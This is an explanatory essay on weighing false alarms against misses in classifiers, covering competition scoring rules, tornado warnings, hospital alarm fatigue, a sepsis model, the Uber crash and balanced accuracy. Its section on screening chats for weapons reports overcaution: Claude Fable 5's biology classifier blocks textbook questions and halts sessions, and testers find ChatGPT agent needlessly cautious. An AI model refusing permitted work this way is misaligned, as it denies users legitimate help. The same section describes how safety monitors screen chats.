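*Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) contains two mistakes that could confuse anyone looking up the results. It defines "Track 1" as the total cost and "Track 2" as a percentage that averages macro F1 (a score that gives every species equal weight) with the rates of the four confusions, but the results swap these labels. The printed formula for the percentage also adds the error rates where it should subtract them from 100, so a perfect classifier would get 9%. The 2023 task page has the correct formula, which gives a perfect classifier 100%.

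Even in the correct version, the score cannot fall below about 27%, because a misclassified snake counts towards only one of the four confusions. The organizers wrongly say it can fall to 0%. In 2023 the last-placed team scored 39.9% with a macro F1 of practically zero.

In 2024 the costs did not affect who won. The team upupup came first with a total cost of 1,840 and a percentage score of 83.6%, and all nine teams finished in the same order on both scores. In 2023 word2vector had the lowest total cost, 908, while BBracke had the highest macro F1 and a cost of 1,409. Venom may not be the reason the winners differed, since macro F1 also gives rare species far more influence than the total cost does.

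Total costs can mislead when regions' test sets differ in size. Picek and colleagues describe the costs in southern Africa as relatively low and suggest that the region has fewer harmless species that mimic venomous ones. The winner's total cost was 358 there and 1,844 in India. But the southern African test set had 462 observations and the Indian one had 2,395, so the cost per observation was about 0.77 in both regions, compared with 0.24 in Central America.

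The organizers conclude that every team did better when it trained its classifier with penalties like those in the score, which they acknowledge is to be expected. More surprisingly, the penalties sometimes improved ordinary identification too. When jack-etheredge trained with the costs of the four confusions, its F1 also rose, although F1 does not take venom into account.

### When the cost of a false alarm depends on the others

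Giving every false alarm the same penalty implies that the hundredth is as much trouble as the first. The 2022 PhysioNet Challenge, a competition to detect heart disease from sound recordings, used both a fixed ratio and a more flexible scheme. *Heart Murmur Detection from Phonocardiogram Recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashinejad and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which come from 1,568 patients aged 21 or younger whom doctors screened in northeast Brazil. A classifier had to classify murmurs as present, absent or unclear, and separately predict whether a full examination had found anything abnormal.

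The organizers scored murmur detection with a weighted accuracy in which a patient with a murmur counts 5, an unclear case 3 and a patient without a murmur 1. The score is the total weight of the correctly classified patients divided by the total weight of all patients. The weight depends only on the true class, so missing a murmur lowers the score equally whether the classifier answers "absent" or "unclear". Yet the organizers' screening procedure refers patients classified as "unclear" to an expert, but not those classified as "absent".

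The second scheme adds up what screening would cost. The program costs $10 per patient, treatment $10,000, and a late or missed treatment $50,000. The cost of experts follows a curve that the organizers drew up with clinicians. Experts cost an average of $1,000 per patient seen if they see half of all patients, and $10,000 if they see all of them, because that far exceeds the clinic's capacity.

The best threshold therefore depends on how busy the experts are. Finding a sick patient saves $40,000, the difference in cost between a missed treatment and a timely one. On the curve, one more referral costs about $244 when a quarter of the patients are already seeing an expert, so it is worthwhile if the probability of disease exceeds 0.6%. When half are, it costs about $4,300 and the threshold rises to about 11%. PhysioNet (2022) ranked entries by weighted accuracy on the murmur task and by cost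 on the other task.

### Where the numbers come from

Of these costs, only the PhysioNet curve comes with a report that the organizers asked clinicians, and they don't explain the 5, 3 and 1. Neither FungiCLEF overview gives a reason for the costs of 100 and 1. Stockholm University's *IDA 2016 Challenge* (2016), the original call for the truck competition, explains that the 500 is the cost of missing a fault that may cause a breakdown, but not how the amount was chosen. It doesn't mention accidents, although the same system supplies the brakes. The SnakeCLEF organizers say they chose their costs to illustrate the idea, and they do not claim that the costs reflect real risks.

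SnakeCLEF and FungiCLEF show how arbitrary such choices can be, since some of the same people organized both competitions. SnakeCLEF penalizes a missed venomous snake 2.5 times as heavily as a false alarm, while FungiCLEF's poison penalty treats a missed poisonous mushroom 100 times as heavily. There is no obvious medical reason for a gap that large. In a choice between one venomous and one harmless snake species, "venomous" has the lower expected penalty once its probability exceeds 2/7, or 29%. For mushrooms, the threshold for answering "poisonous" is 1%.

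FungiTastic, a larger collection of fungi from 2025, keeps the costs of 100 and 1, but its *Cost-sensitive Classification* page invites users to define their own. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (2024) introduces a second dataset from Scania, which records how each truck's condition changes over time. Its five classes depend on how soon a component will fail, and each of the 25 pairings of true and predicted class has its own cost. Missing a failure again costs much more than a false alarm, as *Towards Contextual, Cost-Efficient Predictive Maintenance in Heavy-Duty Trucks* (2024) explains. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* reduces the five classes to "healthy" and "at risk", takes costs into account in training, and uses the 25 official costs to set the threshold.

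FungiCLEF dropped the penalties from its score in 2025. The task that year was to recognize rare species from at most four training observations each. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) reports that the winner's first five guesses included the right species 78.9% of the time, and suggests that such a list could help experts who check the identification. The score counts an answer as correct even if the first four guesses are edible species and the mushroom is the poisonous one listed fifth.

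## How many false alarms can a hazard detector afford?

A classifier that raises an alarm for every item has perfect recall but is useless, because anyone who hears the alarm learns nothing about the item.

If a hazard is rare enough, nearly all of a detector's alarms are false, even if its recall is excellent. People may then start to ignore them, as they would an alarm that never stops.

### Why most alarms about a rare hazard are false

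Suppose a detector checks N items and a share p of them is hazardous. Call its recall R and its false alarm rate F.

- There are N × p hazardous items, and it catches N × p × R of them.
- There are N × (1 − p) harmless items, and it raises a false alarm for N × (1 − p) × F of them.

Dividing the hits by all the alarms cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

If the detector always raises an alarm, R and F are both 1 and the precision is p, the prevalence. The precision is also p whenever R equals F, for example if a coin toss decides whether each item triggers an alarm. An alarm is evidence of a hazard only if hazardous items set it off more often than harmless ones do.

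Suppose a detector sounds very good, with a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and one item in 10,000 is hazardous. A million items then include 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which is 9,999. Its accuracy is 99%, but only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in 102.

Changing the two rates has very different effects on precision:

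| Recall | False alarm rate | True alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 102 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 50% | 1% | 1 in 201 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

Perfect recall would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth makes each alarm about nine times as likely to be true. For half of the alarms to be true, pR must equal (1 − p)F, so when the hazard is rare and recall is good, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the prevalence. A false alarm rate of 1% is 100 times the prevalence here.

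Precision also changes when the detector moves to a place where hazards are more or less common. With one hazard in 100 items instead of one in 10,000, the same detector would be right in exactly half of its alarms. A designer who tests it on a collection with many hazards, as most test collections have, will measure a higher precision than users will get.

Even when only one alarm in 102 is true, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm, by the reasoning in an earlier section. But that calculation includes only the trouble a false alarm causes on the day, and leaves out any effect on how people respond to the next alarm.

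### Do people stop listening?

A tornado warning protects only the people who act on it. Suppose a weather service warns of 70% of tornadoes and 60% of people take shelter when they get a warning. Then 42% of the people in a tornado's path shelter because of a warning. If the service raises its recall to 80% by issuing more false warnings, and only half of the public still responds, that figure drops to 40%, so the warnings protect fewer people despite the higher recall.

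Whether people behave like this is harder to establish. In *The societal impact of the tornado warning process* (2008), the economists Simmons and Sutter noted that many people believed false alarms reduced the response to warnings, but that there was little evidence for it. They tested the idea in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using a regression model of deaths and injuries in tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. The share of warnings that turn out to be false varies across the United States, so they could check whether tornadoes do more harm where that share is higher, other things being equal.

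Simmons and Sutter estimated that tornadoes caused 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. The estimates varied with the area and period over which they calculated that share. They found that longer notice before a tornado reduced casualties by a similar amount. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms in exchange for more detections, or the reverse.

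This evidence is indirect, since the study counted casualties and did not observe whether anybody ignored a warning. Places with many false warnings may also differ in ways that a regression does not capture. Surveys have looked at behavior more directly, and they disagree. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to report taking protective action. Oddly, the actual share did not predict people's estimates of it. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no link between a county's share of false warnings and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take shelter.

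False tornado warnings plausibly lead to deaths, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tornado warnings are also a mild test of whether false alarms are dangerous, because most people get only a few a year and each comes with a visible storm.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than that. Drew and colleagues, in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked by hand, 89% were false.

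Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people to respond more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital to find out whether it happens. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. This is a correlation, and nurses with many alarms may just have been busier.

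Some nurses' alarms come from fixed limits on heart rate or oxygen. Newer ones come from trained classifiers, and the best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied the model to 38,455 past hospital stays and compared its alerts with what had happened to the patients:

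| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The recall is 33%, the false alarm rate is 17% and the precision is 12%. High recall usually brings more false alarms, but here the hospital would have had many false alarms and still missed two thirds of the cases. A model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate, compared with 80% for this one.

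The 843 hits are an overestimate of the model's benefit, because doctors had already recognized and treated many of these patients. Only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics, which works out to 38 alerts for each patient the model might have helped. MedCity News (2021) quotes Wong's summary that the model was "firing significantly often" with minimal benefit beyond usual practice. The study did not measure whether staff grew tired of the alerts, but alarm fatigue is a likely consequence.

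MedCity News also reported, incorrectly, that the model classified only 63% of patients correctly. The 63% is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. This measure does not depend on a threshold, and a model that scored patients at random would get 50%.

Epic disputed the results, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a case, which can change the recall calculated from the same alerts. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought that its definition of a case, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and of little clinical use.

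A later Michigan study suggests why the model might look better to its maker than to a doctor. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues computed the same kind of score using predictions up to different points in a patient's stay. The score was 87% with predictions from the whole stay, 62% with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model apparently picked up signs that doctors already suspected an infection. An alert that follows the doctor's own suspicion may count as a hit in the table, but in practice it only interrupts the doctor.

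### A car that waited one second

Worry about false alarms can also go too far. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
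| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in its lane, and planned to steer around it |
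| 1.2 | Recognized a bicycle directly in its path and an emergency, and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Stopped suppressing, sounded a warning and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had detected an object more than five seconds earlier, so the sensors had not failed. Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's past positions and had to work out its movement again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

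Uber deliberately made its software wait one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no signal that the second had begun.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. In the preceding 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking makes such crashes more likely, though we can't tell from this count how many of the 25 began with a false alarm.

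We can estimate how much that one second mattered from the recorded speeds. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A second later, it was about three and a half metres away. The local police calculated that the car could slow down at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres, plus the distance it covered before the brakes took full hold. Full braking at once would therefore have prevented the collision or made it much less violent.

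However, Uber had also limited the braking itself. The software could not brake harder than 0.71 g or build up the braking force quickly. If a crash was unavoidable within those limits, it only sounded a warning and began to slow down gently. At 0.71 g the car would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop, so under Uber's rules the crash was already unavoidable when the wait began, and removing only the wait would have changed little.

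Both restrictions relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. The operator was watching a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also found that Uber had not done enough to prevent such inattention, which is a typical result of supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019).

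Volvo, which made the car, had also fitted it with emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

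After the crash, Uber let the software brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also made the software keep an object's history when the object was reclassified. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If the alarm is false, braking gently at four seconds is far less harmful than braking violently at one. Better tracking would have reduced the danger of both false alarms and misses, while the wait reduced the danger of false alarms but increased the danger of misses.

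### Screening chats for weapons

AI laboratories face the same problem with text. A chatbot that can explain how vaccines work might also help somebody make a biological weapon, so laboratories use classifiers to screen chats and block some answers. The hazard is extremely rare because very few users want a weapon, but a single miss could do enormous harm.

In 2025 OpenAI published test results for the two classifiers that guard ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The first is fast and checks only whether a chat is about biology. Chats it flags go to a slower classifier, which checks whether the content could give real help with a weapon.

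| Classifier | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First: is it about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Second: is it dangerous? (difficult cases only) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the first threshold so that recall would be at least 95%. For every 1,000 chats about biology, this classifier catches 960 and flags about 340 on other subjects. Calculating the false alarm rate from the formula requires the prevalence, which OpenAI does not state. If one chat in 20 were about biology, the rate would be 1.8%. These false alarms do little harm because they only lead to a second check.

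A false alarm by the second classifier blocks a legitimate answer. On the difficult cases, for every 1,000 dangerous items, it caught 838, missed 162 and wrongly flagged about 460 harmless ones. These results don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI had chosen borderline material and examples that an earlier version had missed. Recall is probably higher on more obvious requests. Precision could be higher or lower, since ordinary harmless chats are easier to recognize but there are also far more of them.

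A classifier's scores depend heavily on the choice of test cases. A few months earlier, for its report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had tested a similar monitor on 309 unsafe conversations, and it missed four, a recall of 98.7%. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reused the ChatGPT agent classifiers and repeated their figures without a new test, although a different model may write different answers for them to judge.

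OpenAI says it optimized for recall, accepting lower precision, and warns that the system will sometimes block safe uses. Specialists it hired to test ChatGPT agent reported 25 instances in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious in safe conversations about biology.

Checking in two stages is a good way to reduce false alarms about a rare hazard. In the earlier example with a million items, the detector raised 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If a second detector with the same error rates checks only those alarms, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it keeps 98 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones. Precision rises from 1% to about 50%, while overall recall falls only from 99% to 98%. Real classifiers tend to make errors on the same items, so the gain will be smaller. The second stage examines only about 1% of the items, so it can use a slower, more thorough classifier.

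Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, moved to a two-stage design for the same reasons. *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced its first version in 2025, which raised the share of harmful test requests that Claude refused from 14% to over 95%. It also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The version in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds only about 1% to compute use, because a check of Claude's internal activity that takes very little compute screens everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to the second stage. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

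Suppose ten requests in a million seek help with a weapon. The first version would refuse about 3,800 additional harmless requests per million. The newer one would refuse about 500 requests in total, so at least 490 of them would be harmless. Its precision would be at most 2%, even though its false alarm rate of about 0.05% is low for a hazard detector.

### When almost every biology question sets off the alarm

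In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with something close to an always-alarm classifier for biology. The classifier blocked nearly all biology questions, and an older, less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a weapon substantial help that was not available elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

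The blocked questions included some from school textbooks. A June 2026 report on the Chinese news site ifeng describes tests by The Verge in which Fable 5 would not explain mitochondria, the causes of hay fever or how asthma drugs work. The older model answered almost all of these questions in full. The blocks also made Fable 5's abilities harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model hand over roughly 8% of the tasks in a general test, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

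For most users, a false alarm therefore meant a somewhat worse answer, which did them much less harm than a refusal would have. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose harmless requests set off the classifier and whose sessions sometimes stopped mid-task.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what is harmless. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology questions that went to the older model by about 85%. Nearly all of the reduction must be in false alarms, since hardly any of those questions can have come from people who wanted a weapon. If recall stayed the same, each remaining alarm is now six or seven times as likely to be true. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research content (material that could serve either medicine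 or weapons), but it did not publish a recall figure. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

Professional biologists gained the least. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it isn't yet usable for biological research or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledges. Biologists' false alarm rate is far above average because their ordinary work resembles the work the classifier is meant to stop. Developing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against. An average over all traffic, such as 0.05%, almost completely hides this higher rate.

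Both companies are trying to solve this by checking the user as well as the question. OpenAI has been building a program that gives vetted life scientists detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons, and Anthropic plans something similar for its most capable models. Bad intentions are presumably even rarer among vetted researchers than among the public, so if a classifier treated both groups alike, nearly all its alarms about researchers would be false. The vetting also acts as a classifier, and its misses are the people it wrongly approves.

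## What does balanced accuracy correct, and which costs does it assume?

Accuracy can reward a detector that never raises an alarm, and recall rewards one that always does. Balanced accuracy gives both of them the same poor score. It is the plain average of the recalls of all classes. With two classes, these are the recall on hazardous items and the specificity, which is the recall on harmless ones:

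balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

Finley's recall of 54.9% and specificity of 97.4% give him a balanced accuracy of 0.76. The rival who never predicted a tornado had higher accuracy than Finley but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. A forecaster who always predicted a tornado would also get 0.5.

With n classes the formula is

balanced accuracy = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

where Rᵢ is the recall on class i. A macro score is the average of a per-class measure with equal weight for each class, so macro recall is the same number under another name.

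Suppose a test set has 900 harmless mushrooms, 90 that upset the stomach and 10 deadly ones, and a classifier's recall on the three classes is 98%, 80% and 30%. Its accuracy is 95.7%, but its balanced accuracy is 69.3%, because the ten deadly mushrooms carry a third of the weight in the balanced score. Classifying one more deadly mushroom correctly would raise that score by 3.3 percentage points, while classifying one more harmless mushroom correctly would raise it by less than 0.04.

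### What a score of 0.76 means

Opitz, in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives three interpretations of macro recall, and all of them work for Finley.

The simplest way to interpret balanced accuracy is as the chance of a correct answer in a two-step random draw. For Finley's forecasts, a coin toss chooses between the occasions with a tornado and those without, and then one occasion is drawn at random from the chosen group. The chance that Finley's forecast for it was right is 76%. With more classes, the first step is to pick one of them at random, each with equal probability.

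Balanced accuracy is also the ordinary accuracy you get after scaling every class to the same size. Finley's data had about 54 times as many occasions without a tornado as with one. Multiplying his 28 hits and 23 misses by 54 gives roughly 1,511 hits and 1,241 misses, while the 2,680 correct negatives and 72 false alarms stay the same. Accuracy on the enlarged table is 76%.

The last interpretation involves a fair bookmaker, who pays more for a correct bet on a rarer class. Finley stakes one coin on each forecast. A correct "tornado" pays 2,803/51, or about 55 coins, and a correct "no tornado" pays 2,803/2,752, or about 1.02. He collects about 4,269 coins for the 2,803 he staked, a profit of 0.52 coins per bet. The rival who never predicts a tornado wins 2,752 bets and breaks even.

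In general the profit per bet is n × balanced accuracy − 1, so a forecaster makes money only with a score above 1/n, the chance level. A classifier that ignores the item and answers "class i" with some fixed probability has that probability as its recall on class i. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average recall is 1/n however the classifier distributes its guesses. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with two classes, but 50 times the chance level with a hundred.

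To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, designers can rescale the score so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1:

rescaled score = (balanced accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

In the bookmaker's terms, this score is the share of a perfect forecaster's profit that the classifier earns. Finley's score is 0.52. A negative score means the classifier does worse than guessing.

### Peirce's index, and Youden's

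With two classes, the rescaled score simplifies to

J = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false alarm rate

and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. The letter stands for Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950. It is the same score that Peirce had published in 1884 in response to Finley, and meteorologists call it the Peirce skill score.

Murphy describes how Peirce arrived at it. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the predictions and that somebody guessing at random makes the rest. The guesser says "tornado" with some probability r, whatever the weather. Then

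recall = i + (1 − i)r

false alarm rate = (1 − i)r

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, Peirce's measure of success. Finley's table is what we would expect if a prophet had made 52% of the forecasts and a guesser who said "tornado" about once in 18 times had made the other 48%.

Peirce used this as a measure of skill, not of what forecasts are worth. The same short article has a separate formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Anyone who picks a hazard detector by its balanced accuracy uses the measure of skill in place of the measure of profit, and so accepts the costs built into that score.

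### The price of a miss

Suppose a test set has H hazardous items and S harmless ones. The shortfall from a perfect score is

1 − balanced accuracy = misses / (2H) + false alarms / (2S)

Each miss costs 1/(2H) and each false alarm 1/(2S), so a miss counts S/H times as much as a false alarm. If p is the prevalence of the hazard, this ratio is

(1 − p) / p

For Finley it is 2,752/51, or about 54. Some other examples from earlier sections show how far it can move:

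| Items | Share hazardous | False alarms that equal one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household waste with one battery in 1,000 items | 0.1% | 999 |
| Finley's forecasts | 1.8% | 54 |
| FungiCLEF 2023 mushrooms | about 2.5% | 39 |
| TorNet radar samples, first version | 6.3% | 15 |
| TorNet radar samples, third version | 15.7% | 5.4 |
| Two classes of equal size | 50% | 1 |
| Electronics depot where most items contain a battery | 80% | 0.25 |

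Leaving harmless storms out of TorNet cut the price of missing a tornado by nearly two thirds, although the tornadoes themselves are the same.

At the depot, balanced accuracy is higher for the wrong detector. Of 1,000 items, 800 contain a lithium battery. One detector misses 40 batteries, which go to the crusher, but raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is 0.975. Another finds every battery but also flags 20 harmless items, which are pulled off the belt, so it scores 0.95.

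The same arithmetic gives extra weight to errors on any rare class, dangerous or not. In a test set with 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other class, balanced accuracy would weight an error on a truck 4.4 times as heavily as an error on a car.

*A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (Hu and Dong, 2014) derives the costs implied by twelve measures. When the hazard is the rarer class, balanced accuracy implies a cost of 1/p per miss and 1/(1 − p) per false alarm, which gives the same ratio, (1 − p)/p. The paper calls a measure "proper" for imbalanced data if an error on the small class costs more than an error on the large one. Balanced accuracy passes this test, while accuracy and F1 fail. The test depends only on class sizes. For a rare hazard, it correctly favors measures that penalize misses more than false alarms, but it can't show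 whether 54 is the right ratio.

Youden's index gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, so a missed patient counts as much as a false alarm only when half of the patients are ill. If a quarter are ill, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and the ratio reverses if three quarters are ill. Youden seems to have missed this. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (2010), Smits quotes his statement that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives".

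Smits compares three thresholds for an invented test on two groups of 120 people, one with 25% ill and one with 75%. Each threshold has the same recall and specificity in both groups. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, Smits's cost-weighted index picks the highest threshold for the first group and the middle one for the second. Youden's index picks the middle one for both, because the relative costs it assumes change with the share of people who are ill. Smits doubts that any oncologist would think a missed lung cancer is worse in a woman than in a man merely because fewer women have it.

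### Why the score stays the same when prevalence changes

Many people recommend balanced accuracy because it does not depend on prevalence. Opitz calls a score prevalence-invariant if it stays the same when the number of items in each class is multiplied by any positive factor and the proportions of right and wrong answers within the class are kept fixed. Balanced accuracy meets this definition because each recall is a proportion within one class, but accuracy does not, because it weights each class's recall by that class's prevalence.

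Balanced accuracy can ignore prevalence because the weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm changes with prevalence. If there are twice as many harmless items and the false alarm rate is unchanged, there are twice as many false alarms, so the score can only stay the same if each one counts half as much. A single-number score therefore can't both ignore prevalence and give each miss and false alarm a fixed weight.

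A score that ignores prevalence is convenient for comparing how well two teams' classifiers separate the classes when their test sets have different proportions of each class. When choosing a detector for one site, however, the evaluation should account for the prevalence there and weight each error by the harm it does.

Balanced accuracy's invariance to class size assumes that additional items are like the ones already in the class. The second version of TorNet breaks this assumption because its harmless storms are easier to classify as well as fewer, so a detector's specificity can change too.

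Opitz lists four other properties that a macro score might have: it does not fall when the classifier gets an item right, it responds to which class an error falls in, it is an average over classes, and it has a known upper limit for guessing. Of the measures Opitz analyses, only macro recall has all five. That is a good argument for using macro recall to describe a classifier, but none of the five properties concerns harm.

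### More alarms for a better score

An earlier section derived the best threshold from the two costs. Putting in the ratio (1 − p)/p gives

threshold = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p) = p

A classifier with reliable probabilities maximizes its balanced accuracy by raising an alarm on every item that is more likely than average to be hazardous. For Finley, that means forecasting a tornado whenever the chance exceeds 1.8%.

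Suppose he had issued another 540 tornado forecasts and 11 of them had come true. His false alarms would have risen from 72 to 601, and his precision would have dropped from 28% to 6%. His balanced accuracy would have risen slightly, from 0.761 to 0.773, because he would have added 48 false alarms for each additional hit, and the score rises as long as that number is below 54.

CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's index approaches plain recall when events are rare. Slides by Stephenson add that a forecaster can therefore raise the index by predicting the event more often than it occurs. Always raising an alarm still gives a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, but for a rare hazard balanced accuracy tolerates many false alarms, and it doesn't account for people who stop responding to them.

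Whether that is too many depends on the real costs. If a designer thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, balanced accuracy matches that judgment only when about 1% of items are hazardous. Smits describes a setting where the implied costs make sense. When a health service screens people for a rare disease, a positive result may only send them to a doctor, so a false alarm does little harm. When most patients have the disease, a positive result may lead directly to an invasive procedure, so a false alarm does more harm. The costs in this example change with prevalence, but they need not do so for mushrooms or batteries.

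### Three requirements for rare and severe events

The best-developed case for Peirce's index comes from Ebert and Milne, two philosophers who study forecasts of avalanches, tornadoes and similar events. They argue that a measure of skill for such forecasts must meet three requirements:

- **Better than chance.** It should give no credit for successes that random forecasts would also have had.
- **Direction of fit.** It should judge the forecasts against the events, and not the events against the forecasts.
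- **Weighting of errors.** A miss should count for more than a false alarm.

The second requirement goes back to an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the shopping doesn't match the man's list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. Ebert and Milne think a forecaster is like the detective, because a forecast should match the weather. Recall and specificity fit this view because they start from what happened and measure how much of it the forecaster got right. Precision starts from the forecasts and measures how often the predicted events happened.

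On these grounds they compare Peirce's index with other scores, including the Heidke and Clayton scores. The Heidke score measures how far the number of correct forecasts exceeds what chance would produce. The Clayton score is precision minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts that were followed by a tornado.

| Score | Corrects for chance | Direction of fit | Weights errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
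| Accuracy | No | None | Equally |
| Heidke | Yes | Incoherent | Equally |
| Clayton | Yes | Wrong | Wrong way round for rare events |
| F1 | Not built in | Mixed | Equally |
| Peirce | Yes | Right | Misses count more for rare events |

The argument about direction of fit is convincing for measuring a forecaster's skill, but weaker as a reason to ignore precision when choosing a warning system. Ebert and Milne would not use precision even to break a tie between equally skilful forecasts, and propose accuracy instead. Someone deciding whether to leave the house after a warning would probably prefer precision.

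For the requirement about errors, they give an example of two forecasts with the same accuracy, 98.8%:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Peirce's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.823 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.498 |

Forecast A has more false alarms but fewer misses, so it scores higher, as expected. The Heidke score gives both forecasts 0.619, and the Clayton score reverses the two results.

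The example is flawed, though, because forecast A covered 6 events and forecast B covered 10, while the paper's own second requirement is that the events should stay fixed. The point still holds if both cover the same 10 events and 500 quiet occasions. A forecast with one miss and five false alarms then scores 0.89, and one with five misses and one false alarm scores 0.498, although both again have an accuracy of 98.8%.

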